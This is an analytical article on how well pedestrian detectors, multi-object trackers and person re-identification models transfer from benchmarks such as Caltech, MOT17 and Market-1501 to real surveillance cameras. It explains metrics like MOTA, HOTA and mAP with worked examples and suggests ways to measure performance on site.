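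To choose anchor sizes, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele sorted the labelled pedestrians in the Caltech training data by size, divided them into ten groups with the same number of people in each, and used the boundaries between groups. Most people in Caltech appear small, so most of the anchors were small. Because a typical Caltech pedestrian is only 80 pixels tall and 40 wide, the team also doubled the size of the input image and made the network process it in finer steps. Together with two changes to the training procedure, these adjustments cut the miss rate from 21.0% to 10.3%. They make sense for Caltech, but on a camera hanging just above head height in a corridor, many people would appear far larger, and the small anchors would be of little use.

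Other specialised designs assume a fixed ratio of width to height. This suits people walking upright but probably not people crouching or lying on the floor, whom an operator may care about most.

The direct evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks, because it probably mixes results from two sets of labels. Hasan and colleagues report that when Faster R-CNN was trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, the version with the pedestrian adjustments had a miss rate of 21.1%, against 17.6% for the plain version. They say they used Caltech's corrected labels, but 21.1% is almost exactly the figure Zhang, Benenson and Schiele had published for the original labels. The earlier paper gives 16.0% for the corrected labels, so the adjustments might have turned out to help slightly if both versions had been scored on those.

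CSP, which has no anchors, may also have transferred worse because it detects people in a single pass, rather than because it was tuned for the benchmark. Cascade R-CNN works in several stages and realigns the features to a rough box before deciding. Hasan and colleagues themselves suggest that this difference accounts for some of CSP's failures on small and hidden people. Specialised detectors did transfer worse in these tests, but it isn't settled how much of that was due to tuning for the benchmark.

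The training scenes were the other cause, and the evidence for this one is stronger. Caltech has nearly 43,000 training images but only about one pedestrian for every three images, and 1,273 different people, all recorded in one city and one season. CityPersons has fewer than 3,000 training images but over 19,000 different people. Even this more varied data doesn't guarantee that a detector will work as well on a new dataset. Cascade R-CNN missed 17.4% of daytime pedestrians in EuroCity Persons when trained on CityPersons and 6.9% when trained on EuroCity Persons itself, although the two datasets are very similar in camera position, image resolution and geography.

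### What varied training images added

If narrow training scenes are the problem, training on more varied ones should help. Hasan and colleagues tried this with two datasets. CrowdHuman has 15,000 images from the web, with an average of 23 people in each. Wider Pedestrian has 90,000 images, mainly from street views and surveillance cameras.

On Caltech, Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 6.2% when trained on Caltech's own video, compared with 3.4% when trained only on CrowdHuman and 3.2% when trained only on Wider Pedestrian. Both of the lower rates also beat every specialised detector in the table above. Training on Wider Pedestrian and then on EuroCity Persons, whose street scenes are closer to Caltech's, reduced the miss rate to 2.5%, still without training on any Caltech images.

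The gain was uneven, though. Training on CrowdHuman raised the miss rate on Caltech from 7.4% to 11.2% for pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, but lowered it from 55.3% to 32.3% for heavily hidden people. People in web photographs are often close to the camera and block one another, which may explain both results. With this training, a system watching a long platform would miss more of the people far from the camera.

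On harder datasets, training on web images worked less well than training on local ones. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate on CityPersons was 15.1% after training on CrowdHuman and 11.2% after local training. On EuroCity Persons, the rates were 17.9% and 6.9%. Training on Wider Pedestrian and then EuroCity Persons lowered the miss rate on CityPersons to 9.7%, slightly better than local training alone, so the order and mixture of training data matter as well as the amount.

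### Newer detectors and harder conditions

By 2022 researchers were replacing the older convolutional backbones with transformers, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. Hasan and colleagues tested one, Swin, in the same Cascade R-CNN detector. It did better than HRNet on familiar data and between similar datasets. When trained on CityPersons and tested on EuroCity Persons, for example, it had a miss rate of 14.8%, compared with 17.4% for HRNet. But when trained on CrowdHuman and tested on Caltech, its miss rate was 10.1%, about three times HRNet's 3.4%. Hasan and colleagues thought transformers were more prone to overfitting and that researchers hadn't yet learned how to tune them, so this result may not hold for current models. It does show that one detector can do better than another under a small domain shift and worse under a large one.

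In 2023 LSFM became the first detector to beat the human baseline on Caltech, with a miss rate of 0.87% against 0.88%. The margin is trivial, and the humans saw only single frames, but detectors had closed a tenfold gap in seven years. Khan and colleagues also trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. After training on CityPersons, LSFM missed 11.7% on Caltech, while the older Cascade R-CNN missed 8.8%. After training on EuroCity Persons the gap was wider, 13.1% to 8.1%. LSFM did better when both were trained on EuroCity Persons and tested on CityPersons, missing 9.4% to Cascade R-CNN's 10.9%. LSFM's superhuman score on Caltech was therefore not enough to tell whether it would beat Cascade R-CNN on the same test images when both were trained on other datasets.

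Performance also drops where people overlap or the light is poor. LSFM's miss rate for heavily hidden pedestrians was 35.8% on Caltech and 31.9% on CityPersons, even though it was trained on each dataset. On TJU-Ped-Traffic, which includes night scenes, it missed 18.7% of the mostly visible pedestrians and 56.2% of the heavily hidden ones. TJU-Ped-Traffic differs from Caltech in many ways, so the difference in miss rates can't be attributed to darkness alone. Khan and colleagues used only daytime images from EuroCity Persons and left night scenes and non-traffic settings to future work.

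Thermal cameras don't need visible light, but their detectors also perform poorly on unfamiliar footage. *Descriptor: LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset* (2026) compares versions of YOLOv8n, a small modern detector, trained on several infrared datasets. LLVIP was far larger than most of the others, yet the versions trained on it did poorly on other datasets. This is consistent with the Caltech results, though the evidence comes from only one detector.

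Open-vocabulary detectors, a kind of vision-language model, learn from a broad range of images paired with text, so a user can type what to look for instead of training a detector for each type of object. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) tested frozen detectors on a range of datasets without first giving them any images from the target dataset, and found that modern methods were still brittle despite advances in open-vocabulary learning. The paper covers objects in general, so it doesn't give a miss rate for people on a platform. Broad training is a reason to try a detector, but a buyer should still measure how well it performs in the trial.

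The cross-dataset results don't show how well detectors work on overhead surveillance cameras. The images in Caltech, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons all come from cameras in cars, at roughly the height of a driver's eyes. Switching to a ceiling camera changes the view more than switching to another car, because the camera sees heads and shoulders from above and the body may hide the legs. Miss rates on overhead cameras could therefore be higher than in any of these tests, unless the training images included such views.

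The other gap is that the standard scores don't separate pedestrians by age or skin colour, only by height in pixels and by how much of the body is visible. An average miss rate of 5% could therefore conceal a much higher rate for children, for example. CityPersons also leaves out of its pedestrian score the 17% of labelled people who are riding, sitting or in an unusual posture, so the score is the same whether a detector finds them or misses them. A railway that wants to detect people sitting on the edge of a platform would have to count those cases itself.

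### How much tuning on site recovers

Vendors can fairly object that technicians adjust a detector to the site where they install it. If they have labelled images from the site's cameras, they can also train the detector further on those images (fine-tuning). The cross-dataset figures would then describe how well the detector works when first installed and underestimate how well it works later.

Fine-tuning works. Hasan and colleagues took detectors trained on Wider Pedestrian and EuroCity Persons and trained them further on the target dataset.

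| Test set | Detector | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | Cascade R-CNN | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| CityPersons | CSP | 9.8% | 7.1% |
| Caltech | Cascade R-CNN | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Caltech | CSP | 8.6% | 2.4% |

CSP gained more each time, and on CityPersons it overtook Cascade R-CNN. A specialised detector may therefore be a reasonable choice for an operator who can retrain it, but a general one is safer otherwise. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate for heavily hidden people on CityPersons also fell, from 37.7% to 28.0%, though that still leaves more than a quarter of them undetected.

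Zhang, Benenson and Schiele's Faster R-CNN detector did worse at first but improved more with further training. After training on CityPersons, it missed 16.0% of pedestrians on Caltech. Further training on Caltech cut that to 5.1%, slightly better than the 5.8% from training on Caltech alone.

The closest comparable result for fixed cameras is for vehicles. *BMD-45* (2026) describes a dataset of traffic-camera images from cities in developing countries. On these images, the detector RT-DETRv2-X had a mean average precision (from 0 to 1, higher is better) of 0.336 after training on UA-DETRAC, an older traffic dataset, and 0.838 after training on the local images. UA-DETRAC has 1.21 million labelled boxes but only about 8,200 different vehicles, because each one appears in many frames. The size of the gap suggests that local images can matter even more for fixed cameras than for cameras in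 cars, although this test involved vehicles rather than pedestrians, and the detectors were trained on local data instead of being fine-tuned on it.

These gains depend on labels that few operators have. The CityPersons training set contains 2,975 images with nearly 20,000 people marked by hand. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele's detector missed 24.6% of pedestrians when trained on an eighth of those images (about 370), 17.8% with half and 15.1% with all of them. It hadn't been trained on pedestrians before, so an operator who starts with a good pedestrian detector should need fewer images. But these studies measured the effect of retraining, and a technician who only draws zones and adjusts the threshold on each camera isn't retraining the detector to recognise a new view.

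Fine-tuning can also narrow the range of footage a detector handles well. Detectors trained only on Caltech did very well there but missed over a third of the pedestrians in CityPersons. An operator who tunes on summer footage from 20 cameras should therefore test the tuned detector on footage kept out of training, including some from other cameras and some from dark or rainy days. Otherwise the trial, like the benchmark, won't measure how well the detector works in conditions it wasn't trained on.

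## Multi-object tracking: does the metric count what an operator needs?

A detector can find two people on a platform at noon and two people a minute later, but it can't determine whether they are the same people. Trackers do this by linking detections of the same person over time, and many surveillance tasks depend on it. A loitering alarm has to time how long one person has stayed, and a guard following a suspect on screen needs the box to stay on that person. Researchers rank trackers with scores that combine several kinds of error, so a buyer should check which errors a score counts before comparing scores.

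### How a tracker links detections

Most trackers use a method called tracking by detection. Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, describe a very simple version, SORT, which goes through four steps for each new frame:

1. **Detect.** A detector draws boxes around people, and SORT keeps those with a confidence above 50%.
2. **Predict.** SORT estimates where each person it is already tracking should be now, assuming that they keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating position and speed from noisy measurements.
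3. **Match.** SORT measures how much each predicted box overlaps each new box, and chooses the pairing with the greatest total overlap. It rejects pairs that barely overlap.
4. **Start and end tracks.** An unmatched box starts a new track with a new identity number, after a short probation that filters out one-off false detections. A track that finds no match ends after a single frame.

Someone who walks behind a pillar therefore comes out with a new number. Bewley and colleagues accepted this because such cases were rare and handling them would have complicated the tracker, but stations have many pillars. A later tracker, DeepSORT, also compares people's appearance, so it can sometimes recognise a person who reappears. ByteTrack (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) keeps a lost track for 30 frames in case the person returns. It also uses low-confidence boxes, which most trackers discard. A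 detector's confidence often drops when someone is half hidden, so ByteTrack tries to match these boxes to existing tracks that have no better match.

### Three scores for one short video

MOTA, or multi-object tracking accuracy, is the oldest of the three main scores. It adds up misses (FN), false boxes (FP) and identity switches (IDSW), and divides the total by the number of hand-drawn boxes (GT). An identity switch occurs when a person's number differs from the one they had when the tracker last found them.

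MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW) / GT

IDF1 pairs each real person with at most one track for the whole video, choosing the pairs whose boxes match best. Boxes that match within a pair are identity true positives (IDTP). The tracker's other boxes are false positives (IDFP), and the other hand-drawn boxes are false negatives (IDFN).

IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

*HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) proposed a third score, which gives equal weight to finding people and to telling them apart. Its detection part is DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP). Its association part, AssA, is an average over all correct boxes. Each correct box belongs to a person and a track, and its value is the number of boxes that the person and the track share, divided by the number that belong to either of them.

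HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

The published figure is an average over 19 settings of how closely a box has to fit.

Now suppose Ana and Ben are both in view for ten frames, which gives 20 hand-drawn boxes. Three trackers process the video, and every box they draw on a person fits exactly. The first finds both people in every frame but swaps their numbers when they pass each other after frame 5. The second also finds both in every frame but gives each a new number after frame 5. The third keeps the numbers right but misses each person in two frames.

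| Tracker | Misses | Identity switches | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the numbers | 0 | 2 | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| Gives new numbers | 0 | 2 | 90% | 50% | 71% |
| Misses four boxes | 4 | 0 | 80% | 89% | 80% |

The tracker that swaps identities makes two switches across 20 boxes, so its MOTA is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. IDF1 pairs each person with at most one track, and each track follows Ana for five frames and Ben for the other five. Ten boxes therefore match, ten count as false positives and ten as false negatives, which gives an IDF1 of 20/40, or 50%. HOTA is the square root of detection accuracy (DetA) times association accuracy (AssA). DetA is 100%. Each correct box belongs to a person and a track that share five of their 15 distinct boxes, so AssA is one third and HOTA is about 58%.

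A guard who clicked on Ana would have been watching Ben for half the video, yet this tracker has a higher MOTA than the one that never confused them. If the camera had recorded ten times as many frames, the same swap would have given a MOTA of 99%, because there would be more boxes but the same number of switches. IDF1 and HOTA would not change.

Only HOTA separates the first two trackers, and the difference matters in practice. *Fast and Lightweight Online Person Search for Large-Scale Surveillance Systems*, by Specker, Moritz and colleagues, describes a system for finding a person across a camera network. The system could tolerate some broken tracks, because these only make the same person appear several times in the search results. Identity switches did more harm, because the system stores one average description of appearance per track, and a switch mixes two people's appearances in that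 average.

MOTA also doesn't count some mergers as errors. If one person leaves the picture and the tracker gives the same number to the next person who enters, MOTA can still be 100%. A loitering alarm would treat the two passers-by as one person who had stayed.

### Why MOTA mostly measures detection

Luiten and colleagues found that, for the ten best trackers on MOT17 in April 2020, detection errors outnumbered identity switches by about 99 to 1 on average. Across 175 trackers, a version of MOTA that ignored switches explained more than 99% of the variation in the full score.

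ByteTrack's results on MOT17 show how little identity switches affect MOTA. It made 25,491 false detections, 83,721 misses and 2,196 identity switches, for a MOTA of 80.3%. With no identity switches, its MOTA would have been only about 0.4 percentage points higher.

MOTA also favours trackers that miss people over trackers that draw false boxes. A tracker that finds 90% of people, but with half of its boxes wrong, scores zero, while one that finds only half the people, with 90% of its boxes right, scores 44%. Luiten and colleagues consider this particularly harmful for surveillance, where they think missing someone is usually worse than drawing an extra box and that observers can easily ignore extra boxes. That last claim is doubtful if each extra box can raise an alarm, since false alarms can take up an operator's whole shift.

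Luiten and colleagues showed 230 people pairs of tracking results on which two scores disagreed, to see which score better matched human judgement. Excluding ties, participants agreed with HOTA over MOTA 62% of the time, and tracking researchers 79%. However, the clips lasted six seconds, and over half the participants were computer vision researchers. The study is good evidence that HOTA suits researchers, but weaker evidence that it suits operators, who might need to follow someone for ten minutes.

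HOTA also has component scores, which are more useful to a buyer than the total. Association recall falls when a tracker splits one person into several tracks, and association precision falls when one track covers several people.

| Task | Most damaging error | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden zone | A missed person, or a false box in an empty zone | Detection recall and precision |
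| Counting people across a line | A track that breaks or swaps at the line | Error in the count itself |
| Loitering | A broken track, which restarts the clock | Association recall |
| Following a suspect | A track that moves to someone else | Association precision |

### How scores rose, and what better detectors contributed

Early results overstated how well trackers worked. Dendorfer and colleagues note that researchers typically tuned their trackers to each video and reached over 90% accuracy on well-known PETS sequences. When the MOTChallenge organisers ran a contest on six new sequences in 2015, the best tracker had a MOTA of 12.7%. Tuning accounts for only part of the gap, because the new videos were also harder, with dense crowds and some night-time footage from a moving camera.

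On MOT17, scores then rose quickly.

| Tracker | Year | Detections | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 2016 | Supplied by organisers | 43.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| Tracktor++v2 | 2019 | Supplied by organisers | 56.3% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| CenterTrack | 2020 | Own | 67.8% | 64.7% | 52.2% |
| FairMOT | 2020 | Own | 73.7% | 72.3% | 59.3% |
| ByteTrack | 2021 | Own | 80.3% | 77.3% | 63.1% |

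On the more crowded MOT20, FairMOT had a MOTA of 61.8% and 5,243 identity switches, while ByteTrack had a MOTA of 77.8% and 1,223 switches. But the last three trackers in the table used their own detectors, so the table doesn't show how much of the progress came from better tracking.

Bewley and colleagues tested how the detector affects tracking scores by changing only the detector. SORT's MOTA rose from 15.1% with the hand-designed ACF detector to 34.0% with a deep network. The MOTA of MDP, a more elaborate tracker, rose from 24.0% to 33.5%, so its nine-point lead over SORT disappeared. SORT's identity switches, however, increased from 224 to 274.

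Five years later, Zhang and colleagues varied the matching method and the detector separately on MOT17. When they kept the detector fixed and replaced SORT's matching with ByteTrack's, MOTA rose only from 74.6% to 76.6%, but identity switches fell from 291 to 159. When they kept ByteTrack's matching and replaced a very small detector with a medium-sized one, MOTA rose from 64.4% to 75.3% and IDF1 rose by nine points, yet identity switches increased from 161 to 200. Some of that increase may come from detecting more people, since a tracker can switch identities only for people it detects.

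Better detection therefore produced most of the gain in MOTA and also helped trackers follow people for longer, while better matching nearly halved the identity switches but hardly changed MOTA. A buyer who wants to follow suspects could easily dismiss the two-point gain from better matching, even though it was more useful to them than the 11-point gain from better detection.

Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on the first half of each video and tested it on the second, so the test footage resembled the training footage, as it does in most pedestrian benchmarks. The detector would probably miss more people on new cameras, and a tracker can't recover many of them. Dendorfer and colleagues found that the leading trackers removed many of the detector's false boxes but recovered only a few of the people it had missed.

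### Similar clothes and irregular movement

In *DanceTrack*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested whether perfect detection is enough for tracking. They gave a simple matching rule hand-drawn boxes instead of a detector's output. The rule linked boxes that overlapped from one frame to the next, without using appearance or predicting movement. They ran it on MOT17 and on their own dataset of 100 videos, mostly of group dances, where dancers often wear the same clothes and keep changing places.

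| With perfect boxes | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | AssA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT17 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| DanceTrack | 98.7% | 63.5% | 72.8% | 53.6% |

MOTA was slightly higher on the dance videos, although the tracker confused people far more often. On MOT17, a very crude rule kept almost everyone's identity when given perfect boxes, so the benchmark barely tested that ability separately from detection. The dance videos were difficult because people crossed in front of each other, not because they moved unusually fast. Their boxes overlapped from frame to frame about as much as the pedestrians' did. Sun and colleagues argue that adding more people, as MOT20 does, doesn't create the same problem, because a crowd walking steadily in one direction keeps its arrangement.

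Existing trackers using real detectors also performed significantly worse on DanceTrack. Railway passengers rarely move like dancers, so DanceTrack probably exaggerates how badly trackers would perform on a railway. But commuters in dark winter coats look alike, as do maintenance workers in high-visibility jackets, and people in a station concourse cross paths all the time. A fight, which security staff would most want to follow, probably resembles the dance videos more than it resembles MOT17.

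Trackers have improved since 2021, so these scores are a poor guide to which one is best in 2026. The test with perfect boxes remains more useful because it describes the videos rather than any particular detector. Even in 2026, a high MOT17 score comes from videos where keeping identities is easy once the boxes are right.

### From one camera to several

Tracking across cameras adds a handover, where the system has to keep a person's identity the same when one camera loses sight of them and another picks them up. One test of this used DukeMTMC, about ten hours of video that has since been withdrawn. IDF1 was designed for this kind of test and suits it better than MOTA, because a wrong handover affects how IDF1 counts every box that follows, while MOTA counts it as one error.

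The chance of an error grows with each camera a person passes. Suppose a system gets each handover between cameras right 90% of the time, and someone passes five cameras. The chance of getting all four handovers right is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the system also has a 95% chance of keeping the identity within each camera's view, the chance of following the person all the way falls to 51%. Real errors aren't independent, since a person in a plain black coat is hard to recognise at every camera. That would concentrate the failures on fewer people, so the system might follow more than 51% of people without an error, but it would do much worse with people in black coats.

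The same person can also look very different from one camera to another. *MEVA* (Corona, Osterdahl and colleagues, 2020) filmed about 100 actors at a training site in Indiana, and one actor was 301 pixels tall on one camera and 89 on another. To identify the actors, the team photographed them every day and gave them GPS loggers. Even with these records, the team labelled only 144 of more than 9,300 hours of video, and an ordinary station has no GPS record of its passengers.

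Synthetic video removes the need to label identities by hand, because the software that generates the people also records who they are. The AI City Challenge, an annual contest that had used IDF1 to rank multi-camera trackers, moved its people-tracking task to synthetic video. This allows much larger tests without filming anyone, but it adds another domain shift. A tracker that does well on synthetic video still needs testing on real cameras with dirty lenses and dropped frames.

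### Keeping up with live video

Benchmarks set no limit on how long a tracker can spend on each frame. Dendorfer and colleagues found that most trackers ran far below the 25 frames per second they counted as real time, averaging about five. The trackers' developers reported these speeds themselves and used different computers, so the figures are rough.

Published tracking speeds do not always include detection. SORT processes 260 frames per second, but this excludes the detector, which does most of the computing. With detection included, ByteTrack ran on a data-centre graphics card at 30 frames per second on MOT17 but only 17.5 on the crowded MOT20 videos, which play at 25. A system with no spare capacity may therefore fall behind when a station is at its busiest.

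Specker and colleagues wanted their system to run on hardware that a police force could afford. For a camera sending 30 frames per second, they aimed to process at least 35, to leave a margin for crowds. They tested the system on two consumer graphics cards, using either DeepSORT or SORT with a computationally light appearance check when a new track starts.

| Image size given to detector | Tracker | GTX 1080 Ti | RTX 2080 Ti |
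|---|---|---|---|
| 320 × 320 pixels | SORT with check | 38 frames/s | 59 frames/s |
| 320 × 320 pixels | DeepSORT | 19 frames/s | 48 frames/s |
| 640 × 640 pixels | SORT with check | 26 frames/s | 40 frames/s |
| 640 × 640 pixels | DeepSORT | 12 frames/s | 30 frames/s |

At these speeds, each card could handle only one such camera with the recommended margin. Newer cards are faster, but an operator with hundreds of cameras still has to pay to process every frame, and shrinking the images is one way to save money. ByteTrack's benchmark scores came from images of 1440 × 800 pixels, about 11 times as many pixels as in a 320 × 320 image. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, shrinking the images to 928 × 512 lowered MOTA by only 1.6 points. Shrinking them much further would mainly affect the tracking of people far from the camera, who already cover few pixels.

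Analysing fewer frames also reduces computation, but it makes matching harder. Someone walking past at 1.4 metres per second moves about 5 centimetres between frames at 30 frames per second. At two frames per second they move 70 centimetres, more than the width of their body, so their old and new boxes may not overlap. A tracker then has to rely more on predicted movement or on appearance. Zhang and colleagues saw this on a driving dataset with a low frame rate and a lot of camera movement, where comparing appearance cut ByteTrack's identity switches from 27,902 to 9,140. On MOT17 the same addition increased them from 159 to 216. The best tracker at a benchmark's frame rate may therefore be the wrong choice for a camera that sends two frames per second.

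Poor network connections also drop frames from live video, and a tracker that doesn't account for them will misjudge how far people have moved. Specker and colleagues numbered the incoming frames and moved the predictions forward whenever some were missing. Their system also discards the oldest waiting frames when it falls behind. MOTChallenge doesn't test how trackers handle missing frames, because its videos are complete.

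### Measuring identity errors on site

Calculating MOTA, IDF1 or HOTA for a working station would require someone to draw a box around every person in every frame. Specker and colleagues ran their system on real surveillance footage that nobody had labelled, so they could show sample tracks that lasted several seconds despite shadows and passers-by, but not how often tracks failed.

Judging by the benchmark results, a system with a better detector will probably find more people in the field, provided that the detector works on the new cameras. Identity errors will probably be more common where people look alike and cross paths. But there is no way to convert a MOTA of 80%, or even a HOTA of 63%, into the share of suspects that a system will follow successfully through a particular station.

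An operator can estimate the share of people the tracker follows correctly without drawing any boxes. Staff pick 100 people at random from recordings made at different hours, follow each one by eye, and note whether the tracker's number stays the same from entrance to exit. They also record whether each failed track broke off or moved to someone else. If 20 of the 100 tracks fail, the true failure rate is probably between about 12% and 28%, which is precise enough to decide whether a guard can rely on the tracker. People who pass behind pillars or through a crowd need a separate sample, because tracking failures among them would barely show in an average over a quiet day.

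## Person re-identification: from closed test sets to open camera networks

When someone walks out of one camera's view, re-ID software has to find them again in images from another. On the best-known re-ID benchmark, leading models rank the right person first in well over 95% of searches. But operators' cameras rarely provide the benchmark's conditions. The model has trained on people filmed at the same site, the cropped images are mostly clean, the person sought is always in the gallery of images being searched and still wears the same clothes, and the gallery never grows. Judging a re-ID score requires removing these conditions one at a time and looking for a measurement of how much each contributed.

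### How a model ranks a gallery

A re-ID model is usually a neural network that turns a cropped image of a person into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training pushes the vectors for images of the same person close together and those for different people apart. An operator starts a search by selecting a query image of the person sought. The software measures the distance from the query's vector to every vector in the gallery. It then sorts the gallery from nearest to farthest, though the top image may still show a stranger in a similar coat.

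Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked image is correct. Rank-10 accuracy is the share with at least one correct image in the top ten. Mean average precision (mAP) also depends on where the other correct images appear in the ranking. For each query, researchers average the precision at every position that holds a correct image, then average the results over all queries.

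Suppose the gallery contains three images of Ana. One model ranks them first, fourth and tenth, and another ranks them second, third and fourth.

First model: (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3 = 60%

Second model: (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 64%

Only the first model has a correct match at rank 1, but the second has the higher average precision. A guard who has to act on the top result would prefer the first model, while a detective who wants every sighting of Ana would prefer the second, because the detective would find them all in the first 4 results instead of the first 10.

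### Market-1501 from baseline to saturation

Researchers recorded Market-1501 in front of a supermarket at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its 32,668 images show 1,501 people, 751 for training and 750 for testing. The test has 3,368 queries. *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (2026) uses a version with 15,913 gallery images, including 2,798 distractors that match nobody. The scoring ignores gallery images that show the same person from the same camera as the query, so a model has to match people across cameras.

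The 2015 baseline on Market-1501 had a rank-1 accuracy of 44.4% and an mAP of 20.8%, according to *A framework with updateable joint images re-ranking for Person Re-identification* (2018), which also lists a later method at 84.9% and 69.1%. The best result in *Divide and Conquer the Embedding Space for Metric Learning* (2019) was 98.9% and 88.8%. Rank-1 accuracy had more than doubled in four years and was close to its maximum. In *Improving Person Re-Identification with Temporal Constraints*, Dietlmeier, Hu and colleagues (2021) note that some methods beat humans at rank 1 on Market-1501, but consider re-ID far from ready for large real-world searches.

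### Training at one site and searching at another

In *Benchmarking Person Re-Identification Datasets and Approaches for Practical Real-World Implementations* (2023), Huaman, Sumari and colleagues tested how models perform at a new site without retraining. They used four methods and three datasets: Market-1501, DukeMTMC from North Carolina and CUHK03 from Hong Kong. The table gives results for MGN, which did best, and BoT, which generally did worst.

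| Tested on | Trained on | MGN rank-10 | MGN mAP | BoT rank-10 | BoT mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 99% | 89% | 99% | 86% |
| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | 87% | 37% | 71% | 22% |
| DukeMTMC | DukeMTMC | 97% | 82% | 96% | 77% |
| DukeMTMC | Market-1501 | 77% | 39% | 49% | 15% |
| CUHK03 | CUHK03 | 95% | 76% | 92% | 67% |
| CUHK03 | Market-1501 | 47% | 22% | 15% | 4% |

Changing the training site cut mAP by more than half in every case. On CUHK03, it also widened MGN's lead at rank 10 over a method that had scored almost as well, from three points to 32. Of the four methods, only MGN splits the image to examine different parts of the body, which Huaman and colleagues suggest helped it cope with new sites.

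Training on several sites recovered part of the loss. MGN scored 37% mAP on Market-1501 after training on DukeMTMC, 39% after CUHK03 and 52% after both. It still scored 52% when the researchers limited the combined set to about the size of the largest single dataset, so the gain came from variety, not just more images.

The problem also persists between two similar sites. Dietlmeier and colleagues trained six models on images from Cleveland's airport and tested them on five cameras at Dublin's. The best rank-1 accuracy was 72%, and no model had an mAP above 38%. Even these results probably overstate the models' accuracy. The test had only 71 people to search for, and they tended to wear distinctive, often bright clothes, because the annotators found it hard to match people in dark clothing.

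Accuracy also varies widely between new sites. Specker and colleagues trained the re-ID model for their person-search system on two datasets and tested it on a third, rotating among Market-1501, DukeMTMC and a set of drone images. Rank-1 accuracy averaged about 46%, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy at a particular station.

DukeMTMC has been unavailable from its source since 2019, when Duke University took it offline because the team had filmed people outdoors and released the images openly, which went beyond what the university's ethics board had approved. The Dublin researchers blurred the faces in their own dataset, citing earlier work that found blurring barely affects re-ID accuracy.

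### Automatic crops and steeper cameras

The Cleveland images come from Karanam and colleagues' airport dataset, which uses automatic crops. The same combination of network and distance measure came first on both datasets, with a rank-1 accuracy of 64.3% on Market-1501 and 42.7% on the airport images.

Bad crops can't account for the whole 22-point drop, because the airport's cameras also looked down more steeply and the crowds changed with the flight schedule. The airport images were easier in one respect, since the detector rejected people who appeared small. The gap at rank 10 was only about ten points (86.2% against 76.0%), so someone who checked the top ten images would have lost less accuracy at the airport than the rank-1 scores suggest.

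The software extracted 9,651 different people from the airport recordings, but only 1,382 of them, or 14%, appeared on two or more cameras. If an operator had searched the other cameras for a randomly chosen passenger, there would usually have been no correct match.

### When the person may not be there

A ranked list always has someone at the top, even when the person sought is absent, so a system that raises alerts also needs an operating threshold. Huaman and colleagues tested such a system on two-minute videos from two cameras in Graz, Austria, with 73 people to search for. A detector cropped an image of each person it found, and the re-ID model compared these images with the query. If the scores passed the threshold, the system raised an alert and showed the operator up to 20 candidates.

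The researchers measured two rates. The finding rate is the share of videos containing the person in which the system raised an alert and included them among the candidates. The true validation rate is the share of alerts in which the person was among the candidates. These correspond roughly to recall and precision, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × finding rate × true validation rate / (finding rate + true validation rate)

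| Method | mAP on Market-1501, trained there | Best F1 in Graz, trained on all three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MGN | 89% | 81% |
| SBS | 88% | 71% |
| AGW | 88% | 56% |
| BoT | 86% | 45% |

The best and worst methods on Market-1501 were also the best and worst in Graz, but the gap between them grew from three points to 36. The tests across datasets were a better guide, since MGN and SBS already had a clear lead there. They were less useful for choosing training data. MGN did better in those tests when trained on Market-1501, but in Graz it had a higher F1 when trained on DukeMTMC, 76% against 69%.

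An F1 of 81% is encouraging for a model that had never trained on images from Graz. It could mean, for example, that the system finds 81% of appearances and that 81% of its alerts are right. But each F1 in the table uses the threshold that scored best on the test itself, while an operator has to choose a threshold without knowing which matches are correct.

As with abandoned bags, most alerts are false because the person being sought rarely appears. If the system raises a false alert in just 1% of 40-second clips, 100 cameras would produce about 2,160 false alerts a day, and someone would have to check several faces and coats in each. Watching for one person across a city's cameras therefore requires a far lower false alert rate than searching a short recording in which they probably appear.

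### Changed clothes, longer gaps and greater distances

Most re-ID models rely heavily on clothing. Karanam and colleagues describe colour and texture as the most descriptive aspects of a person's image, which explains why even a hand-designed method based on them did well in 2016. Taking off a coat can therefore remove much of what a model compares. Market-1501 scores don't measure this risk, because people in the dataset wear the same clothes across cameras.

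Longer gaps between sightings give people more time to change clothes and add more strangers to the gallery. Dietlmeier and colleagues measured the benefit of a shorter gap at Dublin's airport, where passengers usually passed all five cameras within 30 minutes. Using the same models but searching only images from the half hour after the query raised mAP by 37% and rank-1 accuracy by 30% on average. Giving more weight to sightings soon after the query added about another 10% to each score.

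Operators can use the same method only if their cameras' clocks agree. It also works better in an airport corridor than in a shopping centre, where someone may spend two hours in a shop and come out wearing a new jacket.

A US intelligence research programme called BRIAR is trying to recognise people by combining face, body shape and gait, which change less than clothing. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), the programme aims to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through air turbulence, or from watchtowers and drones. Identifying people in aerial footage is hard even for humans.

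*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) tests FarSight, a system that combines face, body shape and gait, on BRIAR's recordings, which were made from up to 1,000 metres away and at camera angles of up to 50 degrees. In some test clips the face is hard to see, so the system has to rely on the other two cues.

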